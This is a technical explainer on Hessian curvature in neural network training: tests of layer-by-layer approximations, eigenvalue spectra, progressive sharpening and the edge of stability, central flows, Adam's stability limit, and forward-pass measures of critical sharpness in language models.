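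### Testing layer-by-layer approximations

K-FAC and many other approximations ignore curvature between layers. Granziol and Juarev tested this assumption on the Hessian H itself. They treated each transformer layer, which contains several weight matrices, as one block. They drew a random vector v and computed Hv. Then, for each block, they set every entry of v outside the block to zero, computed the product again, and compared the two results within that block. If there were no curvature between layers, the two results would be identical, with relative error 0 and cosine similarity 1.

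| Model | Blocks | Relative error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.6B on WikiText | 28 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek code model, 1.3 billion weights | 24 | 1.21 | 0.004 |

Always returning zero would give a relative error of 1, so the block approximation was only slightly more accurate than that on Qwen and less accurate on the code model.

The Qwen result can arise without strong interaction between any single pair of layers, because each block receives contributions from 27 other blocks as well as its own. A cosine similarity of 0.31 implies that the other contributions together were about three times as large as the block's own. If the contributions are independent and the blocks are the same size, a typical entry linking two layers is about 60% as large as a typical entry within a layer. Entries of that size are substantial, and their effect adds up over many layers.

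The Qwen result is safer evidence than the code model's, which is harder to explain by interactions between layers. With a random v, the contributions from other layers are as likely to point with the block's own contribution as against it, so the average cosine similarity should be close to the ratio of the masked product's length to the full product's. The reported averages imply a ratio of about 0.7, but the similarity was almost zero. Independent noise in the two products would produce this pattern. The products were about 20 times smaller than on Qwen, so rounding error may have been a larger share of them. The model also stayed in training mode, which would leave any dropout on.

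### What the test implies for K-FAC

K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, while the test measured the Hessian. The two matrices sometimes differ only in the entries that link layers, as they did in the earlier two-layer network with loss ½(ab − 1)². At a = 0 and b = 0.5, the Gauss-Newton matrix has no entry linking the layers, so a layer-by-layer approximation of it is exact. The corresponding entry of the Hessian is −1, four times the size of the largest entry within a layer. K-FAC's error can therefore be small even when the error in the Hessian test is large.

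Direct evidence on the Gauss-Newton matrix is more favourable to the layer-by-layer approach. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 150 million weights using steps based on the Gauss-Newton matrix and very large batches. The full matrix reached the target loss in 54 steps. A version that optimised each layer separately took 78 steps, and SOAP, a practical optimiser that uses a layer-by-layer approximation requiring less computation, took 292. Ignoring curvature between layers preserved most of the benefit, so much of SOAP's shortfall must come from its cruder approximation within each layer.

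*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affected a prediction. In small networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, most of the error came from K-FAC's eigenvalues, which EKFAC corrects. Both studies used models with far fewer than a billion weights.

A curvature approximation can produce good training steps and still give a poor estimate of sharpness. Abreu and colleagues had to allow smaller steps in the layer-by-layer version to keep training stable, as one would expect if that version underestimated the curvature along the combined step. For a Gauss-Newton matrix with 28 diagonal blocks, the largest eigenvalue can be up to 28 times the largest eigenvalue of any single block. An engineer who needs the stability limit should use products with the whole matrix.

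Evidence from larger models suggests that interactions between layers matter for compression as well. In *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026) estimated the empirical Fisher of four language models with 350 million to 7 billion weights, including entries that link layers. They then compressed pairs of layers by rounding their weights to 4 bits or setting half of them to zero. Compressing two strongly linked layers together did more damage than the sum of the damage from compressing each alone. The empirical Fisher has no negative eigenvalues, so the links cannot all come from the Hessian's negative curvature. But the estimate is rough, and on a test network with 8,000 weights it captured only 42% of the true Hessian, measured by the squared size of the entries.

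Repeating Granziol and Juarev's test with Gauss-Newton products would show how much K-FAC loses by separating layers. The hessian-eigenthings library already has a Gauss-Newton operator, which needs two forward passes at shifted weights and one ordinary forward and backward pass, and uses about as much memory as a training step.

### The spectrum of a 120-billion-weight model

Granziol and Juarev's largest measurement covers an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion weights. They ran ten Lanczos steps without re-orthogonalisation on 64-token WikiText sequences, with ε = 10⁻⁴. The result included extremely large negative eigenvalues.

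The result shows that the method can run on a model this large, and probably that the loss on these short texts curves steeply downward in some directions. If the Hessian-vector products are exact, no Ritz value can be lower than the Hessian's lowest eigenvalue, so a large negative Ritz value would mean that the Hessian has an eigenvalue at least as negative. But ten steps give at most ten Ritz values per probe, which is too few to describe how 120 billion eigenvalues are distributed.

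The products may also be inaccurate. Granziol and Juarev argue that low precision does not visibly distort the result in only ten steps. But with ε = 10⁻⁴, a unit vector spread evenly over 120 billion weights shifts each one by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is a sixth of the gap between 32-bit numbers near 0.02, so rounding would leave most weights of that size unchanged. Later Lanczos vectors may concentrate on fewer weights and shift those further, so the spectrum could still be roughly right. Granziol and Juarev tested different values of ε only on the much smaller Pythia models.

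They read the negative eigenvalues as a sign that the model has not memorised the text. They add that this may help explain why models hallucinate (make up false statements), because a model's recall of text it has not memorised is inexact. They call the plot only indicative, since they do not know what data OpenAI used.

The link to hallucination is speculation, because the experiment measured neither memorisation nor false answers. Negative curvature comes from the residual term, which disappears when the model predicts every token with certainty. Ordinary text contains many words that nobody could predict with certainty, especially with fewer than 64 tokens of context. A model can also state a fact correctly without having memorised any particular sentence about it. A model can therefore show negative curvature on Wikipedia text and still answer questions about that text accurately.

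HessFormer offers some evidence that negative curvature depends on what a model was trained on. For a Pythia model with 12 billion weights, the negative eigenvalues disappeared on the Pile, its training data, when the sample was large enough, but large negative eigenvalues remained on Wikipedia text. Granziol describes the Wikipedia text as unseen by the model, but the Pile contains a copy of English Wikipedia, so the model had probably seen much of it. A proper test would compare passages known to be in the training data with similar ones known to be absent, and count the model's false answers about each.

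## How does curvature normally change over a training run?

In most runs, sharpness falls briefly at the start, rises to the largest value that the learning rate permits, and then stays close to it. Almost all the other eigenvalues stay near zero for nearly the whole run. Researchers established this pattern mainly on small networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, and later found much of it in language models trained with Adam.

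### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the full Hessian spectrum of several image networks, the smallest with 460,000 weights and the others with at least ten million. After the first 1% of training steps, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. Researchers call these the bulk, and the few much larger ones the outliers.

In classifiers, the number of outlier eigenvalues often matches the number of classes. According to Ghorbani and colleagues, Levent Sagun and co-authors found roughly one fewer outlier than classes in small two-layer networks in 2016 and 2017. *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2024) cites later measurements by Vardan Papyan as evidence of a similar pattern. In its own experiments, the top ten eigenvalues were far larger than the next ten when there were ten classes, and the top two stood out when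 there were two.

A small case suggests why the number of large Hessian eigenvalues can match the number of classes. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) analysed a linear classifier with two classes, in which all the examples of a class sit at a single point and the two points are perpendicular. The Hessian has two positive eigenvalues, and the rest are zero. The same calculation works for ten classes. Because the outputs are linear in the weights, the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, and each class contributes the eigenvalues of its own matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally among the other nine, that matrix has one eigenvalue of 0.1, eight of about 0.011 and one of zero. Ten classes therefore produce ten eigenvalues that are nine times as large as the next 80.

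The pattern depends on the architecture. Ghorbani and colleagues added batch normalisation to networks that lacked it and removed it from networks that had it. The outliers grew large and moved far from the bulk in networks without batch normalisation, but mostly stayed close to the bulk in networks with it. This held for two kinds of image network and for both CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet.

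The bulk of eigenvalues near zero can still matter because there are so many of them. In a trained 32-layer network without batch normalisation, eigenvalues very close to zero made up almost half of the sum of absolute eigenvalues. Negative curvature can also persist to the end of training. An 18-layer network finished training on ImageNet with negative eigenvalues of total size 0.434, against 0.449 for the positive ones. The two nearly cancel in the trace, so the trace alone would not have shown how large either was.

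For a language model, every token in the vocabulary is a class. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* puts the number above 10,000, so a rule of one outlier per class would predict thousands of outliers. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, describe the spectrum differently. In trained convolutional networks and language models, they found that the eigenvalues follow a power law: the k-th largest is about

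λₖ = λ₁k⁻ˢ,

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue and s is a constant. An earlier preprint by some of the same researchers, *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022), found s close to 1. If the largest eigenvalue is 100, the tenth is then about 10, the hundredth about 1 and the thousandth about 0.1.

A histogram of these numbers would also show many values near zero and a few large ones, so the power law and the older description can both fit the same network. They differ on whether a gap separates the large eigenvalues from the rest. In the preprint's tests on a small image network, about ten eigenvalues fell off the power-law line, as would happen with one outlier per class. Networks with random weights failed the statistical test for a power law, so the law appears to result from training.

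### Does learning happen in the sharp directions?

Gur-Ari and colleagues trained image networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a mini-batch. During training, they measured the share of the full-data gradient's squared length that lay in the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors (the outliers), where k is the number of classes. This share started small and quickly rose to nearly 1.

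After about 100 steps, the space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors changed little for the rest of the measurement, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated within it. The space spanned by the next ten changed quickly. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen mostly in the small, stable space. If nearly all of the gradient lies there, a step that uses only that part of the gradient should lower the loss by nearly as much as a full step.

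Song and colleagues tested this idea on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer. They trained each with SGD until about 95% of the gradient's length lay in the top space, then continued in two ways. When they kept only the part of each step in the top space, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. When they removed that part, the loss fell as well as it did with ordinary SGD, even though this discarded most of every step. The convolutional network's training accuracy was only about 53% at the switch, and the transformer's was 69%, so the result is not limited to networks that have almost finished training.

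Their explanation is mini-batch noise. Consider a steeper version of the earlier valley, L = ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so about 99.9% of its length lies along x. Yet y accounts for 0.125 of the total loss of 0.175. Noise from each mini-batch pushes the weights slightly up the steep walls, and the large gradient along x mostly undoes the previous push, so the lasting progress happens along y.

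If this explanation is right, the gradient should leave the top space once the noise stops. Song and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through a run, and the share of the gradient in the top space dropped to almost zero. When they made the opposite switch, it jumped to nearly 1. The noise also points mostly in the steep directions. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) found that, on a ten-class problem, the ten main directions of the mini-batch gradients nearly coincided with the top ten Hessian eigenvectors.

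Other experiments also indicate that most learning happens outside the top space. *BSFA* (2025) separately rescaled the parts of each step inside and outside that space. Rescaling the outside part markedly changed how fast the loss fell, but rescaling the inside part had little effect. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same difference when several machines train separately and combine their weights at intervals.

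The steep directions still matter for stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the top-space part of every step from the start of training. The networks often matched or exceeded ordinary SGD's accuracy, but at larger learning rates training frequently diverged early. A gradient norm that stays high may therefore mostly reflect oscillation along the steep directions, and it is a poor guide to how fast the network is learning.

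### The early fall and progressive sharpening

Kalra and colleagues describe training as typically starting with a fall in sharpness. If the sharpness at initialisation is above 2/η, the loss can rise sharply while the weights move to a flatter region where the learning rate is stable, and training then continues instead of diverging. Researchers call this a catapult.

Sharpness then tends to rise for as long as gradient descent remains stable, which Cohen and colleagues named progressive sharpening. To isolate it, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, using all 5,000 at every step. They set the learning rate to 2/600, which was small enough for sharpness to stay below the stability limit of 600 until the network reached 99% training accuracy. With the square loss, sharpness dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of the run.

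With cross-entropy, sharpness rose for most of the run but fell at the end, because the loss's curvature with respect to the network's outputs shrinks as the network grows confident. With two classes, this curvature is about 90 times smaller at 99.9% confidence than at 90%. A late fall in a classifier's sharpness can therefore simply mean that the network has become very sure of its training labels.

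How much sharpness rises depends on the network and the task. Cohen and colleagues found that it rises less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. When they approximated training with infinitely small steps for VGG-19, an image network with batch normalisation, on the full CIFAR-10 data set, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Keeping sharpness below the stability limit for the whole run would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

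Nobody has fully explained why sharpness rises. Later theories of the edge of stability assume that it rises and describe what happens when it reaches the stability limit.

### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues then trained the small two-layer network at a learning rate of 0.01, for which the limit is 200. When the sharpness crossed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector, and each swing was larger than the last. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss much, so it kept falling. About 215 steps after the crossing, the loss spiked. It then resumed its long-term fall, with many short rises along the way. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

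The same pattern appeared in eleven small architectures, each trained with two losses, in a transformer trained on WikiText-2, and in three standard image networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 data set. The next few eigenvalues also rose and then levelled off near 2/η.

Changing the learning rate during the run shows that the limit holds the sharpness down. Cohen and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 2/200 until the sharpness settled near 200. When they cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000, the sharpness immediately began to climb towards 300.

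Ghorbani and colleagues saw the opposite in a 32-layer image network. After they cut its learning rate at step 40,000, the large eigenvalues shrank substantially and stayed smaller. They trained with mini-batches and momentum, while Cohen and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent without momentum in the experiment above. A lower learning rate may reduce the noise and let the network fit its examples more confidently, which lowers curvature under cross-entropy, but neither study tested this explanation. Because the results differ, anyone monitoring training should not assume that sharpness will always rise after a cut.

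### Why training does not diverge

On a quadratic loss, sharpness above 2/η leads to divergence because the curvature never changes. In a neural network the curvature does change, and the swings themselves reduce it. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, derived this from the third-order term of the Taylor expansion. Suppose the weights are a distance x from the valley floor along the top eigenvector u. The gradient at that point is approximately

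∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where ∇L is the gradient on the valley floor, S is the sharpness and ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness, which points in the direction where sharpness rises fastest. The term xSu drives the swings. It changes sign whenever x does, so it largely cancels from one step to the next. The term ½x²∇S contains x squared and keeps the same sign on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent subtracts it on every step, which moves the weights towards lower sharpness. Wider swings make this effect stronger.

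A loss with two weights, x and s, reproduces the mechanism:

L = ½sx² − s.

The curvature along x is s, and when x is small the loss falls as s rises, so gradient descent increases the curvature. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1s and adds 0.1(1 − ½x²) to s. The stability limit for s is 20. Starting from x = 0.1 and s = 20 gives:

| Step | Size of x | Curvature s | What is happening |
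|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 20.0 | Curvature reaches the limit |
| 10 | 0.15 | 21.0 | Curvature rises by about 0.1 per step, and the swings start to grow |
| 25 | 1.52 | 22.2 | Curvature peaks |
| 32 | 4.64 | 19.8 | Swings peak, and curvature drops below the limit |
| 40 | 0.44 | 16.7 | Swings shrink, and curvature starts to rise again |

Damian and colleagues divide the cycle into four stages:

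1. **Progressive sharpening.** The swings are tiny, and the sharpness rises steadily.
2. **Blow-up.** The sharpness is above 2/η, so each swing is longer than the last.
3. **Self-stabilisation.** The swings become wide enough for ½x²∇S to outweigh the upward push, and the sharpness falls.
4. **Return to stability.** The sharpness is below 2/η, so the swings shrink until the cycle can start again.

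In stage 3, sharpness starts to fall when the swing exceeds √(2α/β). Here α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly ordinary progress on the loss raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² measures how strongly the swings lower it. In the two-weight loss, α and β are both 1, so the threshold is about 1.41, and the curvature in the table peaks as the size of x passes that value. This loss has no minimum, so it illustrates the mechanism but not a complete training run.

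Over many cycles, gradient descent follows nearly the same path as a method that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved this under conditions they checked on standard networks. Their analysis assumes progressive sharpening and covers only the case where one eigenvalue is at the limit.

In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues built a simple function and proved why training on it ends with sharpness just below 2/η. Theorists are still working on the general case. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) approaches it with bifurcation theory, the study of how a system's behaviour changes abruptly as one of its settings changes.

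### What central flows add

When several eigenvalues reach the limit together, the swings along their eigenvectors affect one another, and the exact path of the weights often becomes chaotic. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) avoids this difficulty by averaging over the swings. Its central flow is a smooth curve that follows the time-averaged weights.

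With one eigenvalue at the limit, the derivation takes three steps:

1. Average the gradient formula above over time. The term xSu disappears, because x is positive as often as it is negative.
2. The term ½x²∇S becomes ½σ²∇S, where σ² is the average of x². The averaged weights therefore move as if the loss included a penalty on sharpness.
3. Choose σ² so that the penalty exactly cancels progressive sharpening and the sharpness stays at 2/η. The only value that does this is 2α/β.

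In the two-weight loss, σ² is 2. The central flow holds s at exactly 20, while the actual weights take it above and below.

The general version replaces σ² with a matrix that describes the swings along every eigenvector at the limit. Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested it on a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01. One eigenvalue reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900 and a second at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights throughout and also predicted the size of the swings. A smooth approximation without the sharpness penalty drifted away from the real weights once the run reached the edge of stability.

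The smoothed training loss is approximately the loss on the central flow plus the total variance of the swings divided by the learning rate η. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a total variance of 0.001, the swings add 0.1 to the loss. The loss on the central flow never rises, but wider swings can raise the smoothed loss even while the averaged weights are improving. Evaluating the loss at an average of recent weights removes most of the swings' contribution.

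A higher learning rate speeds up the central flow and lowers its sharpness limit, which keeps the weights out of sharper regions. Two runs with different learning rates can therefore end at different solutions even if both train to the same loss.

The derivation is informal and is supported by how closely its predictions match real runs. The predictions are less accurate at very large learning rates and after large loss spikes, and errors are more common with cross-entropy than with square loss. The theory covers only full-batch training, and extending it to mini-batches is an open problem.

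### The limit for Adam

Large models usually train with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Kalra and colleagues give the limit on its preconditioned sharpness as

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where γ is the strength of the weight decay and β₁ is Adam's memory setting, as before.

The formula comes from the condition that an oscillation neither grows nor shrinks. In Adam's rescaled coordinates, let the weights alternate between w and −w along the top eigenvector, and let λ be the preconditioned sharpness.

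1. The gradient alternates between λw and −λw.
2. Adam's running average of the gradients also alternates, between m and −m. Each new average is β₁ times the old one plus (1 − β₁) times the new gradient, so m = −β₁m + (1 − β₁)λw. Solving for m gives λw(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁).
3. One step has to carry the weights from w to −w, a distance of 2w. The optimiser contributes ηm and weight decay contributes ηγw, so ηm + ηγw = 2w.
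4. Substituting m and solving for λ gives the limit.

At β₁ = 0.9, the factor (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) is 19, so without weight decay the formula gives the earlier limit of 38/η. The factor is large because gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel in the running average. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the limit is about 126,667. Weight decay of 0.1 lowers it by only 1.9, so the weight decay term is usually negligible for monitoring.

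This derivation treats Adam's per-weight step sizes as fixed, but the central-flow analysis of RMSProp (Adam without momentum) shows that they adapt to the local curvature. It also shows that the optimiser's oscillations steer training towards regions where it can take larger steps.

### Small batches and learning-rate schedules

With mini-batches, sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, and Cohen and colleagues found no formula that predicts its level from the run's settings. However, higher learning rates and smaller batches both lead to lower sharpness.

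A one-weight example shows why small batches lower the limit on curvature. Suppose the average curvature is c, but a batch of one example has curvature either 0 or 2c with equal probability. A step with learning rate η multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 1 if the curvature is 0 and by 1 − 2ηc if it is 2c. The average squared distance shrinks only if (1 − 2ηc)² is below 1, which requires c to be less than 1/η. With the full data set, every step has curvature c and the limit is 2/η, so variation between examples halves the largest stable curvature.

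Cohen and colleagues also found a sign that SGD reaches its own version of the edge of stability. Its steps sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the expected training loss, but a smaller learning rate or a larger batch would have lowered it consistently at the same points.

The limit changes during a run as the schedule changes the learning rate. Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers on FineWebEdu, a collection of educational web text, using AdamW and a schedule that raised the learning rate during a warm-up, held it constant and then reduced it. The preconditioned sharpness fell during the warm-up, stayed near the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose as the learning rate fell. They also report progressive sharpening in the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, using a measurement based on forward passes, which takes less computation.

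For example, suppose the learning rate rises from 0.00003 to 0.0003 and later returns to 0.00003. With β₁ = 0.9, the limit falls from about 1.27 million to 127,000 and then returns to 1.27 million, so a tenfold rise in preconditioned sharpness at the end of such a run would be normal.

### What a sharpness reading reports at the edge

Once a run reaches the edge of stability, its sharpness depends mostly on the learning rate. Two full-batch runs at this stage with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02 will have sharpness near 200 and 100, even if their networks and data differ. The second run's lower sharpness is therefore not enough to show that its network found a naturally flatter solution, because the learning rate alone could explain the gap.

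Dividing each reading by its limit makes runs easier to compare. For gradient descent, this ratio is sharpness × η/2. For Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and negligible weight decay, it is preconditioned sharpness × η/38. In a full-batch run, a ratio of 0.3 means sharpness still has room to rise, while a ratio near 1 means the run is at the edge of stability. With small batches, the ratio may level off below 1, so an engineer needs to compare it with a normal run at the same batch size. A ratio of 1 does not by itself indicate a problem, but a run that stays far above its usual ratio may deserve investigation.

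Single readings are also noisy because sharpness rises and falls with each cycle of oscillation. Cohen, Damian and colleagues got slightly cleaner curves by measuring the Hessian at the midpoint between successive sets of weights. This needs no extra Hessian-vector products, but the program has to keep the previous weights in memory.

Some curvature measurements stay informative at the edge of stability. How fast sharpness rises after a learning rate cut and how many eigenvalues have reached the limit both depend on the network and its data. In the vision transformer, the number of eigenvalues at the limit rose from one to two over about 700 steps while the sharpness stayed near 200, so a monitor that recorded only the largest eigenvalue would have missed the change.

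## Can curvature be tracked with forward passes alone?

Forward passes can measure the loss curvature along the optimiser's next step, which is often much lower than the sharpness. A forward pass computes the loss without backpropagation, so it takes about a third as much computation as a gradient. It also works with fast attention code and sharded weights, both of which hinder a second backward pass. Kalra and colleagues developed one such measurement, called critical sharpness, at Meta.

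### Searching along the update

Suppose the optimiser has computed an update direction Δ, so that a step with learning rate η moves the weights from θ to θ − ηΔ. The critical learning rate η_c is the smallest η for which this step raises the loss:

η_c = smallest η > 0 with L(θ − ηΔ) > L(θ).

Critical sharpness is 2/η_c. The factor of 2 puts it on the same scale as sharpness, because a gradient descent step on a parabola with curvature λ leaves the loss unchanged when η = 2/λ. If critical sharpness is above 2/η, the run's next step should raise the loss.

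The search for η_c has two stages. Dayal Singh Kalra and Maissam Barkeshli used an earlier version of the search in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) to choose the learning rate at which warm-up starts.

1. Start from the last measured η_c. If a step of that size lowers the loss, keep doubling η until the loss ends up above its starting value. Otherwise, keep halving η until the loss ends up below it. The last two values tried lie on either side of η_c.
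2. Test the midpoint of this interval and keep the half that contains the crossing. Repeat until the two ends differ by less than a sixteenth, then report their midpoint.

On the valley L = ½(100x² + y²) at the point (0.01, 1), the gradient is (1, 1) and the loss is 0.505. With a first guess of 0.03, the search for gradient descent runs as follows:

| Forward pass | η tried | Loss after the step | Where η_c lies |
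|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.490 | Above 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.567 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.517 | 0.03 to 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.0375 | 0.501 | 0.0375 to 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.04125 | 0.508 | 0.0375 to 0.04125 |
| 6 | 0.039375 | 0.5045 | 0.039375 to 0.04125 |

The midpoint is 0.0403, which gives a critical sharpness of 49.6. The exact value is 50.5.

Kalra and colleagues report that a measurement usually takes five or six forward passes, about as much computation as two gradients. A Lanczos run of 20 products takes at least as much as 40 gradients. The first measurement takes longer if the initial guess is far off, and a measurement after a sudden instability can also take longer. The program stops after doubling or halving the guess 40 times, which changes it by a factor of about 10¹².

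Some readings are poor measures of curvature. If Δ points uphill, as it can when momentum carries the weights past a minimum, even the smallest step raises the loss, and the search keeps halving the step until it stops. If the loss curves downward along Δ, the search may double the step many times before the loss rises. Engineers should therefore check extreme readings before treating them as very high or very low curvature.

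### An average weighted by the gradient

A second-order expansion shows what the search measures:

L(θ − ηΔ) ≈ L(θ) − ηΔᵀg + ½η²ΔᵀHΔ.

The loss returns to its starting value when the last two terms cancel, at η = 2Δᵀg / ΔᵀHΔ. Dividing 2 by this learning rate gives the directional sharpness:

λ_dir = ΔᵀHΔ / Δᵀg.

For gradient descent, Δ is the gradient itself. Write g as a sum of components cᵢ along the Hessian's unit eigenvectors, which are perpendicular to one another. Then gᵀg is the sum of the cᵢ². Since the Hessian multiplies each component by its eigenvalue λᵢ, gᵀHg is the sum of the cᵢ²λᵢ, and so

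λ_dir = Σ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σ cᵢ².

This is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared gradient components. Kalra and colleagues credit the formula to *Stepping on the Edge* (2024), by Vincent Roulet and co-authors. They show that it also holds for adaptive optimisers without momentum, using the preconditioned Hessian and a rescaled gradient.

At (0.01, 1) in the valley, both gradient components are 1, so directional sharpness is (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5. At (0.01, 10), the gradient is (1, 10), so directional sharpness is (1 × 100 + 100 × 1)/101 = 1.98. The largest eigenvalue is 100 at both points.

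The second point shows what directional sharpness misses. With η = 0.1, five times the stability limit, 2/η is 20. Directional sharpness is far below 20, and the next step lowers the loss from 50.0 to 40.9. But that step also multiplies x by −9, and the step after it raises the loss to 65.6. Directional sharpness rises to 50.5 between the two steps, so it gives one step of warning. The sharpness of 100 showed the instability from the start, although it would have been a poor forecast of the first step.

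At the edge of stability, sharpness can stay slightly above 2/η while the loss continues to fall, so sharpness alone is a weak guide to whether the next step will help. The learning-rate tuner in *Stepping on the Edge* instead uses curvature along the update to set each learning rate near the edge. In full-batch tests, it could outperform carefully tuned constant learning rates. According to Kalra and colleagues, it did not beat the usual schedules with warm-up and decay.

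### Which batch, and which limit?

With mini-batches, the curvature that limits a step is that of the batch's own loss. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, define batch sharpness as

𝔼[g_BᵀH_B g_B] / 𝔼[‖g_B‖²],

where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian on a random batch. In small image networks trained with SGD, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size they tried, while the sharpness of the full loss levelled off lower. When they raised the learning rate partway through a run, the loss spiked even though the full-loss sharpness was below both the old and the new limit.

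This matches the earlier one-weight example, where each batch had curvature 0 or 2c and training was stable only for c below 1/η. Only the batches with curvature 2c have a nonzero gradient, so batch sharpness is 2c, which reaches 2/η exactly when c reaches 1/η.

Full-loss sharpness and batch sharpness can be close. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), they were about 200 and 183, with 2/η at 200 and batches of 100 examples.

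Taking the update from one batch but measuring the loss on the full data set can give a misleading result. Andreyev and Beneventano show that the corresponding ratio, 𝔼[g_BᵀHg_B] / ‖∇L‖², settles near 2/η whenever noise makes the weights jitter around a minimum, however flat that minimum is. A run held back only by gradient noise would therefore appear to be at the edge of stability.

Momentum changes the limit for the largest eigenvalue but not for critical sharpness. When Adam oscillates at its stability limit, the weights alternate between w and −w and the preconditioned sharpness λ is 38/η. The running average m is then the current gradient λw divided by 19, so directional sharpness is (m × λ × m)/(m × λw) = m/w = λ/19 = 2/η. Kim and Lee, in *A Simple and Efficient Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, make this point for momentum and adaptive methods in general. The update direction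 already reflects past gradients, so the boundary stays at 2/η.

Kim and Lee also propose two faster estimators, which need only one or two extra forward passes per step. One uses the losses at equal distances on either side of the current weights, and the other uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between predictions before and after a small move. They tested the estimators only in full-batch training on CIFAR-10, where both reproduced progressive sharpening and then oscillated around 2/η. The divergence-based estimator gave cleaner readings.

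### Where critical sharpness departs from sharpness

Kalra and colleagues compared sharpness, directional sharpness and critical sharpness on a four-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD and a learning rate of 0.03. With batches of 500 or 5,000 images, all three rose gradually from the start of training.

With the full set of 50,000 images, sharpness rose steadily, but the other two measures stayed nearly flat and then jumped to the threshold of 67. A monitor based on critical sharpness would not have shown the long approach to the edge of stability. After the jump, critical sharpness oscillated around the threshold, while sharpness stayed mostly above it.

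The second test used the GPT-style transformers described earlier, which have about 100 million weights. Critical sharpness followed the same course as preconditioned sharpness through all three stages of the learning-rate schedule and stayed below the limit for preconditioned sharpness. Kalra and colleagues expected this because the average includes flatter directions, and Adam's momentum would lower it further.

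The two quantities can also differ under newer optimisers. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained a language model with 130 million weights using Muon, which rescales whole weight matrices instead of single weights. Curvature along the update settled near the level at which a step neither raises nor lowers the loss, while a version of sharpness adapted to Muon was substantially higher.

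### The OLMo-2 checkpoints

Kalra and colleagues found that the critical sharpness of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, fell rapidly early in pre-training, then rose through the rest of pre-training and throughout mid-training. The model's developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Pre-training covered 4 trillion tokens of DCLM, a collection of web text. Mid-training, a shorter stage, added 50 billion tokens, about half from DCLM and the rest from sources such as mathematics, academic papers and Wikipedia.

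*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar early fall in the Hessian's top eigenvalues. In models with 93 and 170 million weights, these eigenvalues were very low at initialisation, jumped after the first update and then dropped sharply.

The later rise is harder to interpret because the learning rate was also falling. The schedule would have cut it to a tenth of its peak after 5 trillion tokens, but pre-training stopped at 4 trillion. By then the learning rate was about 19% of its peak, so the limit 2/η had grown 5.4-fold. In mid-training the learning rate fell to zero, which removes the limit. Kalra and colleagues predicted the rise for this reason, but had no run of this size with a constant learning rate for comparison.

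A falling learning rate permits higher curvature but doesn't guarantee it. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, studied more than 100 runs with models of up to 787 million weights. From each checkpoint, they simulated training on a quadratic approximation at several learning rates, after cancelling out negative curvature, to estimate the limit above which the weights diverge. Before decay, the real learning rate was often close to this limit. After a large enough cut, the limit stayed well above the learning rate for the rest of the run, because curvature had not risen enough to close the gap.

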